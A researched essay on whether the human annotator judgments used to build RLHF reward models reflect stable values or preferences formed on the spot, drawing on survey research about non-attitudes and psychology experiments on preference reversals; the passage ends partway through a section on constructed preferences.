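# Do Combined Annotator Judgments Reflect Stable Values or Preferences Made Up on the Spot?

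## How do people's judgments become the reward an AI is trained on?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers use it mainly on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Annotators, who are usually paid, rate or compare outputs. Developers use these judgments to build a reward model, a second model that gives any output a numerical score, and then train the language model to produce outputs that score highly. The method is most useful for tasks such as writing stories, where a program can't check whether the result is good in the way it can check whether code runs.

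Researchers often describe what the reward model learns as "human preferences" or "human values". Both phrases suggest that people already have these and report them when asked. Since the 1960s, survey researchers and psychologists have doubted that answers generally come about that way. People answer questions on which they have no view, and they form views on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. If annotators do the same, some of what the reward model learns does not reflect values that anyone holds.

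### From a choice to a label

In *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert gives the example of an annotator who sees the prompt "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence" and two answers. The annotator picks Answer A, which explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones (Rayleigh scattering), over Answer B, which attributes the colour to the way light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff".

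Many interfaces also ask annotators how much better one response is than the other. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a public dataset of some 40,000 comparisons from the chipmaker NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) offered six grades, from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). Annotators could also reject both responses, and they had to justify their choice in a sentence or two. Anthropic's early interface had eight grades and no tie, so annotators had to favor one response. Before training, developers usually reduce the grades to a binary signal, with one response chosen and the other rejected, as Lambert explains in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The label is then the same whether an annotator thought the chosen response was slightly better or far better. It records only which response the annotator found better, and both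 may be wrong.

Some developers collect labels faster by asking annotators to rank several answers at once. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper behind ChatGPT's forerunner InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so one sitting yields 36 labels, all from the same person in the same frame of mind.

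### From labels to a score

The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams. Each item has a strength $p$, and the chance that A beats B is $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. Writing each strength as $e^r$, where $r$ can be any number, turns this into

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

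Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two answers. If 75% of judgments favour A, the odds are 3 to 1. The formula makes the odds equal to $e^{r_A-r_B}$, so the gap in reward is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. An even split gives a gap of zero, and a 90% majority gives about 2.20. Predictions depend only on the gap, so adding 100 to both rewards doesn't change them. Developers can therefore choose where to put the zero. Ouyang and colleagues put it at the average score of answers that their annotators had written themselves.

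The reward model has to score answers that no annotator has seen, so developers train a language model to produce the rewards instead of working them out pair by pair. They replace the model's last layer with one that outputs a single number, then adjust all its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. They do this by minimising the loss $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

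If three of four judgments on a pair favor A and one favors B, the average loss is 0.69 at a gap of zero, falls to its minimum of 0.56 at a gap of 1.10, and is back up to 0.80 at a gap of 3. The single vote for B keeps the gap from growing past 1.10. If the developers first replace the four votes with the majority verdict, no vote for B remains, and the loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

The 75% is also ambiguous. Three in four people might always choose A while the fourth always chooses B, or each person might choose A three times out of four, depending on the day. The formula returns 1.10 in both cases. Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry model a useful approximation, "not a law of nature", and here it fails to distinguish between two different populations.

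### From the score to the trained model

The language model now receives prompts and writes answers, the reward model scores each complete answer, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a model this way to summarise Reddit posts. The quantity they maximised was not the bare score but

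$$R = r - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and the fraction compares how probable answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is under the new model and under the model before this stage of training. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for drifting away. Without the penalty, the model could wander off into text unlike anything the reward model had learned from, where its scores mean little.

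The procedure produces results that annotators like. Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred their model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times the size that had only been trained to imitate human examples. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of GPT-3, a model of the same size without this training, about 85% of the time.

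Such figures establish less than they seem to. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier paper in the same line, had already warned that testing a model on the people who trained it "does not show that those human evaluations capture what we really care about". Ouyang and colleagues also tested InstructGPT on annotators who had produced none of the training data, and these annotators liked it about as much as the original ones did. But they came from the same vendors, so the result mostly shows that the model also pleases other people hired in much the same way.

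### Many annotators, one number

When several people judge the same pair, developers have to combine their answers, commonly by majority vote. Wang and colleagues instead collected three to five judgments per pair, kept the three that agreed most with each other, averaged them and rounded to the nearest whole number. Suppose four annotators answer +2, +2, +1 and −3, where −3 means the first response is much better. The −3 is dropped, the other three average 1.67, and the dataset records a 2, which doesn't reflect the fourth annotator's view at all. If even the closest three answers were more than two points apart, Wang and colleagues discarded the pair, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something.

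After this treatment, the annotators appear to agree very well. The dataset scores 0.89 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured 0.39 for an older dataset in the same series, using all the individual ratings, including those its makers had filtered out. The comparison is rough because the two figures describe different judgments, but Wang and colleagues themselves attribute their high score partly to the filtering, along with careful recruitment and quality control.

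A majority vote can also hide how much annotators disagreed. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, picked out one pair of summaries on which annotators had split 11 to 11 and another on which they were unanimous. If each pair is given a single label, the two look equally settled.

Often there is nothing to combine, because only one person judged the comparison. Ouyang and colleagues had a single contractor judge most of their comparisons to save money. Even when several people judge a pair, each normally judges it once. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *Position*, a paper on whether RLHF data contain real preferences, that the same person rarely rates the same output again. Developers need several annotators per pair to see whether people disagree, and repeat judgments from the same annotator to see whether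 that person would give the same answer next week.

### Where human judgments enter in 2026

Much of this work is no longer done by people. Developers use programs to check answers in mathematics and coding, use AI models as judges, and write principles for the models to follow. According to Lambert's textbook, the balance between human and AI preference data used for the latest models is not public.

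Developers still use human judgments, though. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the safety report that accompanies the model) has a section on crowd workers. A third-party digest of that card, *Anthropic*, lists their tasks as preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, which means trying to provoke bad behaviour. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic also lists user feedback among the possible training data for a recent Claude model. People also judge which finished model is better. Arena is a company that grew out of a public website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers. By 2026 it was taking in money at a rate of about 100 million dollars a year, Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* of the same course.

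The biggest change may be in what annotators produce. *JudgmentBench* (2026) lists two dominant forms of supervision for tasks without checkable answers: pairwise preferences and rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for a good answer. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news feature about people who train AI to do their own jobs, describes a worker it calls Katya who did both writing and grading. On her first contract, she wrote prompts, ideal answers and detailed criteria, spending several hours on each task. On the next, she graded chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. Mercor, the company that hired her, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Someone who writes a rubric still has to decide how much weight to give tone relative to accuracy, so rubrics raise the same question of whether these judgments reflect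 stable values or preferences made up on the spot.

### What the procedure takes for granted

Ghafouri and colleagues find three assumptions built into RLHF:

1. The annotator has a preference between the answers.
2. The task captures that preference.
3. Combining different people's answers recovers what they share.

All three are plausible for the blue sky. Ghafouri and colleagues grant that many comparisons are like this, with one answer clearly better and annotators who understand the criterion in the same way. They doubt that this holds when annotators judge political neutrality, harm or emotional support, and present evidence from two datasets that it often does not. Developers also use human judgments in safety training, where harm is the main concern, so such cases may not be marginal even if RLHF in practice deals mostly with style and performance, as stated in Manning's *The Nature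 of Preferences*, a preview of a chapter in Lambert's book.

Whether the task captures a preference depends on more than the annotator. Ouyang and colleagues told their annotators to put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same person could rank the same two answers differently under each instruction without having changed their mind about anything. Wang and colleagues found that annotators from one vendor mostly gave strong verdicts, while those from another mostly gave hedged ones. They suspect that the vendors train people differently, though the second group may also have had easier prompts. Annotators can also interpret the same instruction differently, if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting.

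Ouyang and colleagues described what they had recovered by combining judgments as the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their annotators and themselves, rather than as human values.

People can arrive at the same answer in different ways. For example, a town council might ask four residents whether to replace the parking spaces on the high street with a cycle lane. The form has two boxes, "for" and "against".

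Ruth ticks "for". She has wanted the lane for years because she thinks streets should be safe for children, and she judges speed limits and school crossings by the same standard. That standard is a *value*, something a person uses to judge many cases and would endorse on reflection. Her favourable view of the lane is an *attitude*, survey researchers' term for a favourable or unfavourable view of something. Her ranking of the lane above the parking spaces is a *preference*.

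Tom never goes to the high street and has no view about it. He ticks "for" because the form is in front of him, and next month he might tick "against". An answer like this, from someone who has no view, is called a *non-attitude*.

Ines had not thought about the lane either. But the council's letter mentions a child who was hurt there last spring, and after some thought she ticks "for". If the letter had opened with the shopkeepers' takings, she might have ticked "against". Hers is a *constructed preference*, meaning that she formed it while answering, out of what the question and the setting brought to mind. It still carries some information, because she does care about injured children.

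Karl ticks "against". He has thought about the lane for as long as Ruth has, and he cares most about the small shops surviving. He and Ruth will still disagree next year. *Value pluralism* here means lasting differences like this in what people value.

The lane wins three votes to one. The Bradley-Terry formula converts those four votes into a score for the lane that is 1.10 higher than the score for the parking spaces. The gap would be the same if three people with Ruth's convictions had outvoted Karl.

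## Do people give opinions they do not have?

Survey researchers are familiar with people who choose an answer only because the form is in front of them. The most direct way to find them is to ask about something that doesn't exist. In 1947 the market researcher Sam Gill asked Americans for their opinion of the Metallic Metals Act, which he had made up, and offered them four replies, from "a good move" for the country to "of no value at all". Gill reported that 70% gave an opinion.

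The famous 70% figure is poor evidence. Gill's magazine article gave no details of the sample or of how hard the interviewers had pressed for an answer. When the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser looked for records of the study decades later, they found none. Better-documented experiments produced lower figures. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of this research, reports that George Bishop and colleagues asked people around Cincinnati about an invented law, the Public Affairs Act, and 33% took a side. Schuman and Presser asked a national sample about two real but extremely obscure bills, and between 26% and 31% offered opinions.

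One of Schuman and Presser's bills was the Monetary Control Act, which dealt with bank regulation. Many of these respondents seem to have worked out a position from its name, supporting it because they wanted to control inflation and it sounded like a way to do that. Others picked an answer at random to avoid admitting that they didn't know, and a few confused the bill with a real one they had heard of.

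Someone who reasons from the name is expressing a dislike of inflation and would probably give the same answer next month, so asking again would not reveal that they were going by the name. Similarly, an annotator who knows no medicine and always picks the more confident-sounding medical answer would choose consistently, but their choices wouldn't reflect a view about which answer is right.

People also hold opinions on real issues while knowing very little about them. In a Gallup poll that Smith cites, 96% had an opinion on how important it was to balance the federal budget. A quarter didn't know whether the budget was balanced at the time, another 8% thought it was, and only 3% knew roughly how large the deficit was. But people can lack the facts and still have a real view. For example, a person who opposes minimum wages on principle can sensibly oppose raising the minimum wage without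 knowing the current rate.

### When "don't know" is one of the options

The 1978 General Social Survey, a large national survey of Americans, asked people to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. The share who answered "don't know" was 4.7% when the question didn't mention that option and 22.4% when it did. So about 18% of people would place themselves on the scale if "don't know" wasn't offered, but would choose "don't know" if it was. In Schuman and Presser's own experiments, the rise was typically 20 to 25 percentage points.

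Not everyone who says "don't know" lacks an attitude. Some are torn between the options. The national election survey of 1956 allowed for this by including "not sure, it depends" among its answers. Averaged over fifteen questions, about 60% of the responses that took no side came from people with no opinion and 34% from people who were torn. In 1960 the figures were 53% and 41%. Smith also lists studies in which torn people made up 45% to 80% of those who took no side. Other people say "don't know" out of shyness or politeness, or to gain time while they think.

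The psychologist Jon Krosnick's theory of why people answer carelessly applies both to people who have a view and to people who don't. To answer a question properly, someone has to work out what it means, search their memory for relevant information, combine what they find into a judgment, and match that judgment to one of the options. This is tiring, and many people *satisfice*, a term Krosnick took from the economist Herbert Simon, who used it for settling on an option that is good enough. Someone who satisfices mildly goes through all four steps without much care and takes the first option that seems acceptable. People who satisfice strongly skip the memory search and the judgment, and instead agree with whatever the interviewer reads out, give every item on a list the same rating, or pick at random.

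Krosnick expects more satisficing when a question is hard, when the person finds this kind of thinking difficult, and when they don't much care about the result. All three conditions may apply to paid annotators. Offering a "don't know" option removes some empty answers, but it also lets people avoid effort, so it removes some real opinions that they would have had to work out.

An interface that requires a choice between two responses, as Anthropic's early one did, avoids the second loss. But its data doesn't distinguish annotators who are sure from those who have no view, are torn or are tired.

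### The same people, asked three times

A single interview can't show which ordinary-looking answers have no real opinion behind them. To identify them, researchers need to ask the same people the same question again, which is called a test-retest design. The University of Michigan's Survey Research Center did this with a national sample of Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960.

The political scientist Philip Converse reported in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964) that on a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews. If everyone had answered by tossing a coin, about 10 in 20 would have done so.

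People changing their minds would not easily explain why their answers differed between interviews. The overall percentages for and against hardly moved, so the changes in one direction would have had to cancel those in the other almost exactly. If opinions drift, they should also drift further in four years than in two, so people's 1958 answers should have predicted their 1960 answers better than their 1956 answers did. Converse found that the 1956 answers predicted them just as well.

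He argued that only two simple mixtures of people could produce this pattern. In one, some respondents deliberately switch sides at every interview, which he dismissed as nonsense. In the other, which became known as the black-and-white model, part of the population has a fixed view and always reports it, and everyone else answers at random. The length of the gap between interviews makes no difference in this model, because fixed views don't fade with time and random answers are unrelated to earlier ones, however recent.

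Converse tested the model on the question he thought most likely to fit it, which was whether the government should leave "things like electric power and housing" to private businessmen. The question was abstract and far from most people's lives, and little had happened in those years to change the mind of anyone who did have a view. If the model is right, everyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 was answering at random, so the correlation between their 1958 and 1960 answers should be zero. (A correlation of 1 would mean that one answer predicts the other perfectly.) Those who stayed on the same side would be a mixture of people with real opinions and people who happened to guess the same way twice. Using the model's proportions for this mixture, Converse calculated that their correlation should be 0.47. The actual correlations were 0.004 for those who switched and 0.49 for those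 who stayed.

The other questions fitted the model less well. For one, the correlations were about 0.07 and 0.35, while the model implied 0.00 and 0.47. Converse suggested that a small third group had really changed their minds on these issues.

Converse put the share of the electorate with a real view on power and housing at under 20%, but that figure depends on whom he counted. Pierce and Rose (1974), in *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, rechecked his arithmetic. About 1,100 people took part in all three interviews. Around 80 of them never gave an opinion on the question, 420 gave one in some interviews but not others, and 140 said at some point that it depends. Converse counted all 640 as having no attitude. Of the remaining 460, who took a side every time, the model classifies about 250 as answering at random and slightly more than 200 as having a real view.

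Over half of the people whom Converse classed as having no view had admitted this at least once. The other 250 always took a side, and they were a little over half of everyone who did. They matter more for anyone who combines answers, because no one can tell them apart from people with real views in a single interview.

Converse thought that people answer only some questions this way. Party loyalty was far more stable than any policy opinion. Answers about school desegregation, which affected a group that everyone could picture, were more stable than answers about foreign aid. When people had brought up a particular controversy unprompted in their interviews, their answers about it were almost as stable as party loyalty. If annotators are similar, the same person could have a real opinion about rudeness but answer at random about political neutrality.

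### Are the questions at fault?

Several researchers looked at the same interviews and attributed the instability in people's answers to the questions. On their reading, most people do have settled views, and the instability is *measurement error*, a gap between the recorded answer and the view it is meant to record.

Pierce and Rose proposed thinking of an attitude as a range of positions instead of a single point. Someone whose range crosses the border between "agree" and "disagree" will sometimes agree and sometimes disagree, without any change in attitude. Their example is a conservative who supports Barry Goldwater, the 1964 Republican presidential candidate, and who favours integrated schools but opposes federal intervention. The survey asked about federal intervention to integrate schools and let people only agree or disagree. This person might answer differently from one interview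 to the next while holding both views as firmly as ever.

They also showed that the amount of instability depends on how one counts it. Even with party loyalty, Converse's example of a stable attitude, between 1956 and 1958 39% of people changed position on a five-step scale from strong Democrat to strong Republican. The figure drops to 20% if one ignores how strongly people identified with their party, and to 5% if one also leaves out anyone who called themselves independent.

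Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, estimated that nearly all of the inconsistency comes from vague questions and vague answer categories. If it came from respondents who had no views, the errors should be concentrated among uninformed and uninterested people, but Achen found only slight differences between groups. Erikson (1979), in *The SRC Panel Data and Mass Political Attitudes*, found much the same. By one of his methods, the estimated errors were slightly larger among politically sophisticated people.

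Converse had anticipated the complaint about bad questions. He replied that the questions presented the issues as politicians argued about them, and that a bad question should be bad for everyone, rather than work perfectly for one group and not at all for another. He also estimated, from how closely politicians' survey answers matched their votes, that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would take the same side two years later.

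The comparison with politicians is weaker than it looks, because Converse had never interviewed American politicians repeatedly and, as Achen points out, they had received different questions from the public. The public had to agree or disagree that the United States should give economic help to poorer countries even if those countries can't pay for it. The politicians were asked whether they would expand the existing aid programme, reduce it or keep it about the same, which is much easier to answer consistently. The people who brought up an issue themselves are better evidence for Converse, since they had received the same questions as everybody else. Erikson rejected the strict black-and-white model but allowed for a milder version in which people answer reliably on the issues that interest them. This version fits his results only if people's interest in one issue is unrelated to their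 interest in other issues and to their general political sophistication.

### Two populations that give the same answers

An example shows why the dispute was hard to settle. Suppose a question has two sides, opinion is evenly split, and 65% of people take the same side when asked twice.

One population that would produce this consists of fixed believers and coin-tossers. If a share $f$ of people are believers, they always agree with themselves, and the rest do so half the time:

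$$f + \frac{1-f}{2} = 0.65$$

This gives $f = 0.30$, so 30% are believers and 70% are tossing coins.

In another population everyone has a settled side, but each answer has a chance $e$ of coming out wrong, because the person misreads the question or ticks the wrong box. Someone's two answers match if both are right or both are wrong:

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.65$$

Here $e$ is 0.226. Everybody has a view and misreports it 22.6% of the time.

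| Pattern of answers | 30% believers, 70% coin-tossers | All settled, 22.6% misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Two rounds: same side both times | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| Three rounds: same side every time | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Four rounds: same side every time | 38.8% | 36.1% |
| Four rounds: three answers one way, one the other | 35.0% | 45.5% |
| Four rounds: two answers each way | 26.3% | 18.4% |

Three rounds of answers can't separate these populations. Converse had three rounds, and his test would have come out the same way in both. Consider the people who switch sides between the first round and the second. In the population where everyone has a view, one of their two answers must be a mistake, but it is equally likely to be either one. Their third answer therefore matches the second exactly half the time. Converse took this lack of any correlation among switchers as a sign of people without views,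 and here it appears among people who all have them. (The match between the two populations is exact only when opinion is evenly split.)

A fourth round helps, but it helps less if one looks only at people who never change their answer, because telling 38.8% from 36.1% with reasonable confidence would take around 1,400 respondents. People who deviate exactly once are more informative. A single odd answer is common among settled people who sometimes slip, and about a hundred respondents would be enough to detect a gap of more than ten percentage points.

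The truth might also be neither of these. If people's chances of answering "for" were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, they would agree with themselves 66.7% of the time, which is close to Converse's 13 in 20. That population would include people who are nearly certain, people who lean one way and people who could go either way, but no distinct group without attitudes. Smith thought such a continuum more plausible than a sharp division. Converse had considered whether his random answerers were really people in perfect conflict, but rejected the idea because it seemed absurd that a question would leave some people certain and everyone else exactly balanced. However, the absurdity comes from the sharp division, which he also assumed in his own model.

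The statistical corrections for measurement error have the same blind spot. A standard one, which the sociologist David Heise published in 1969, works on the correlations between three rounds of answers. It estimates *reliability*, the share of the variation in answers that comes from lasting differences between people and not from noise:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{r_{12}\, r_{23}}{r_{13}}$$

Here $r_{12}$ is the correlation between the first and second rounds, and so on. In both populations above, every one of these correlations is 0.30, so reliability is 0.30. The method then estimates the stability of people's true attitudes from the first round to the third by dividing the correlation between those rounds by the reliability:

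$$\frac{r_{13}}{\text{reliability}} = \frac{0.30}{0.30} = 1$$

The method therefore estimates that attitudes are perfectly stable even when 70% of people answer by tossing a coin. This follows from how it defines a true attitude, as a person's average answer, since a coin-tosser's average is always halfway between the two sides. Erikson noticed this and called "non-attitude" strictly speaking a misnomer, because every respondent has an average position by definition. With a related method, he estimated the correlation between people's true attitudes four years apart at 0.84. That estimate doesn't show that most people have a view unless one already believes that the noise comes from the questions.

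Hill and Kriesi (2001), in *An Extension and Test of Converse's "Black-and-White" Model of Response Stability*, used four rounds of interviews with Swiss citizens about reducing pollution, spread over nearly two years. They added a third group to Converse's model for people who change their minds for good reasons. The results counted against both Converse's view that people with unstable opinions answer at random and the rival view that deficient questions cause most of the instability. Hill and Kriesi thought that ambivalence explained it best. This fits Zaller and Feldman's (1992) theory that people hold conflicting considerations and answer from whichever ones come to mind.

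### What averaging many questions can show

Researchers can ask many questions about the same area instead of asking one question more often. In 2008 Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder combined people's answers to up to 25 questions on economic policy and compared the combined scores over time. These scores were much more stable than the answers to any single question, and people who knew a lot about politics had only moderately more stable scores than others. The researchers concluded that most of the public has stable policy views, at least on broad areas, and that noise in the individual questions had hidden them.

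The Spearman-Brown formula gives the gain to expect. If one question has reliability $\rho$, the average of $k$ equally good questions has reliability

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.4$ and ten questions, this is $4/4.6$, or 0.87. A person's underlying view shifts all ten answers in the same direction, while the errors partly cancel. Adding up the ten answers multiplies the variance from people's views by a hundred and the variance from noise by only ten, so a ratio of 0.4 to 0.6 becomes 40 to 6.

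Averaging answers to several questions removes randomness only if the questions measure the same thing and their errors are unrelated to one another. The randomness can come from the opinions themselves as well as from the questions. *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* (Freeder, Lenz and Turney, 2019) makes this its main objection to the earlier work.

Suppose that the coin-tossers toss coins on all ten questions, and that each of the believers, who make up 30% of the population, always takes the same side, either for or against more government spending, for example. Reliability is 0.30 for one question and, by the formula, 0.81 for the average of ten. The scores would look very stable even though 70% of the population has no view on any of the questions. The correlation is high because each believer scores at the same extreme in both interviews, while the coin-tossers score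 near the middle in both. Among the coin-tossers alone, the correlation would still be zero, however many questions were asked.

One way to find out which situation holds is therefore to look at different groups separately. Earlier researchers had grouped people by general political knowledge and found small or inconsistent differences. Freeder and colleagues thought researchers should instead measure whether people know which positions belong to which party. They used surveys in the United States and Britain that had asked people for their own position on an issue and for those of the parties or candidates. They counted someone as having this knowledge only if they placed the two sides correctly relative to each other in both interviews, which excludes many lucky guesses.

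In an American panel from 1972 to 1976, the correlation between people's average scores on four economic questions was 0.88 for those who had placed the presidential candidates correctly on all four, and 0.36 for those who had placed them correctly on none. Across six such comparisons, the averages were 0.82 and 0.34. Adding more questions barely raised the correlation for people who knew none of the positions, which is hard to explain if they had settled views that the questions measured badly.

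Freeder and colleagues also reanalysed the 25 economic questions, this time grouping people by how much they knew about politics. Among the least-informed fifth, the correlation between answers over four years rose from 0.22 for one question to 0.52 for all 25 combined. If the questions had been equally good measures of one unchanging view, the Spearman-Brown formula implies that the combined correlation would have been 0.88. Some of the shortfall may come from questions that measure different things or from real changes of mind. Among the best-informed fifth, the correlation rose from 0.49 to 0.86, compared with the 0.96 implied by the formula.

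However, on most issues, only people who knew the parties' positions and also agreed with their own party had stable views. Those who knew their party's position but disagreed with it often had views as unstable as those of people who didn't know it. Freeder and colleagues conclude that between 20% and 40% of Americans hold stable views on a given policy issue.

This makes it unlikely that bad questions are the main cause, since the instability should then affect people who disagree with their party no more than people who agree with it. But it also casts some doubt on the stable answers. Freeder and colleagues don't claim to know whether people choose a party because of their views or take their views from the party. They allow that some respondents may make up an answer on the spot, using the party's position because it comes to mind first. Such a person would give the same answer every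 time, much like the people who worked out a position on the Monetary Control Act from its name.

On abortion and on busing children to desegregate schools, even people who couldn't say where the parties stood had moderately stable views.

### A stable average and unstable answers

Even when a person's average is stable for good reasons, it doesn't show that she has a stable view on each question. Someone with a mild general liking for public spending might have a 70% chance of saying yes to any particular programme, depending on what she happens to think of that day. If an interviewer asks about ten programmes, she will say yes to more than half about 85% of the time, and no to more than half only about 5% of the time. Her total will usually show, correctly, that she favours spending.

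On any single programme, though, she will give the same answer twice only 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$), barely more than the 50% expected from coin flips. She has a real and lasting attitude to public spending but no settled view on the new bridge. A politician can therefore rely on her answers to learn whether she would like higher spending in general, but not to decide whether to build the bridge.

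Developers can run into the same difference when they use annotators' judgments. A hundred comparisons may show quite reliably that an annotator prefers cautious answers to bold ones, but not that the annotator would choose the same answer again in any particular comparison. The label for each comparison records one choice between two particular texts.

### Where the debate stands

Researchers still disagree about how many people hold stable views. Freeze and Montgomery (2015), in *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, analysed American panels from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s, using several measures of each attitude to separate it from the way it was measured. They found surprisingly stable preferences in all three periods and at every level of political sophistication. Freeder and colleagues found stable views in only a minority of people. Part of the difference comes from what the researchers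 count as a view, because a person can have a stable leaning on economic policy without having stable opinions on most specific economic policies.

The evidence that people answer purely at random is weak. Converse's best result fits other populations equally well, and people who have never heard of a law still tend to base their answers on something they do care about. The four rounds of Swiss interviews also weaken the claim that bad questions explain nearly everything, as does the contrast between people who know the parties' positions and people who don't. That contrast deserves the most weight because both groups answered the same questions.

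None of these researchers treats one answer to one question as a reliable record of what someone thinks, yet most annotation data consist of one answer per person to each comparison.

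## Are preferences recalled or made up when someone asks?

Many of the people who took a side on the Monetary Control Act worked out an answer from their dislike of inflation. Psychologists have found that people do something similar with options they understand well. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews some twenty-five years of experiments and concludes that people often construct their preferences on the spot rather than reading them off a "master list".

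Slovic begins with a joke about baseball umpires. One umpire calls the pitches as he sees them, so he believes each pitch really is a ball or a strike and he might get it wrong. Achen thought political attitudes were like this, in that they exist but surveys record them badly. Another umpire says of the pitches, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks many preferences likewise don't exist until someone asks about them.

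This is different from having no view. In the cycle lane survey, nobody could predict Tom's answer, but someone who knew what Ines cares about and what the letter would mention could predict hers fairly well. If she gets the same letter every month, she may tick the same box each time.

Slovic limits the claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. He takes the idea of an "adaptive decision maker" from John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson, who argued that people choose from a stock of shortcuts to suit the task. People might go by the most important feature, ignore whatever the options have in common, or start from a number and adjust it. Two ways of asking the same question can produce different answers if they prompt different shortcuts.

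### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 students pairs of imaginary bets. One pair consisted of

- a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and
- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. The students said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for a ticket to play each one.

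The 173 students chose the safe bet about half the time. But 127 of them put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Only 29 ever chose a long shot and then put a higher price on the safe bet. Choosing one bet but putting a higher price on the other is called *preference reversal*.

It conflicts with *procedure invariance*, the assumption that a person's ranking of two options doesn't depend on the method used to find it. Weight behaves this way, since a stone that is heavier than another on a pan balance is also heavier on a sliding scale.

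Suppose a student chooses the safe bet over the long shot but prices the safe bet at $3.80 and the long shot at $6. If those prices are right, the safe bet is worth the same to her as $3.80, and the long shot is worth the same as $6. Since she prefers the safe bet, she must also prefer $3.80 to $6, which is absurd. An experimenter could even make money from her by selling her the long shot for $6, swapping it for the safe bet, which she says she likes better, and buying that back for $3.80. He would then have both bets and $2.20 of her money, and he could repeat the trades.

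Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether carelessness alone could explain the students' reversals. They supposed that each student truly prefers the safe bet with probability $p$ and sometimes reports the wrong preference when choosing or pricing. Because the students chose the two kinds of bet about equally often, such mistakes should have produced about as many reversals in each direction. But 42.5% of all responses were reversals in the expected direction, and 3.1% were reversals in the other. For mistakes alone to explain these results, $p(1-p)$ would have to be about 0.295, but it can't be larger than 0.25.

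The students had also rated how strongly they preferred the bet they chose. These ratings were as high when they went on to reverse their preference as when they didn't, so the students weren't indifferent between the bets.

In a further experiment, 14 students played for real money. They made every choice and named every price three times, and before the final round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers. Eleven still reversed at least once. When the experimenter then tried to change their minds, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only after he showed them how he could take their money. The other two refused, insisting that their answers reflected how they felt about the bets.

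One student explained that he had looked at the odds when choosing but at the points he could win when pricing, "which gave me two different perspectives on the problem." Lichtenstein and Slovic think this is the usual cause. Someone naming a price starts from the amount to win, because it is already in dollars, and adjusts it down for the risk. The long shot needs a much larger adjustment than the safe bet, which needs hardly any, and people don't adjust enough. When they choose between two bets, they have no such starting point and give more weight to the odds.

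In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding that people's preferences reverse. They listed thirteen possible flaws in the experiments, including that participants might have behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They ran their own version with better incentives and tighter controls, and the reversals remained. Lichtenstein and Slovic also found reversals on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, where they had gamblers choose and price bets (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*). On one pair, 87% of those who chose the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot.

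### How the format decides what counts

The same thing happens without gambling. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic asked people to choose between two road safety programmes, and 67% chose the one that saved more lives but cost more per life saved. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in whatever figure would make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers imply that only 4% of them would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

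When people choose, they seem to look for a reason, and "it saves more lives" is a good one. When they have to fill in a number, they need to trade lives against money, and they give the money more weight. In another experiment Slovic describes, 41% of people reversed their preference, choosing cleaner air over a better computer but putting a higher price on the computer.

Preferences also depend on whether people see the options together. Hsee and colleagues (1999) describe a study with two political candidates, one who would bring 1,000 jobs to the district and one who would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People who judged the candidates separately rated the one with 1,000 jobs more favorably, presumably because it is hard to tell whether 1,000 is a lot. When people saw both side by side, they preferred the one with 5,000.

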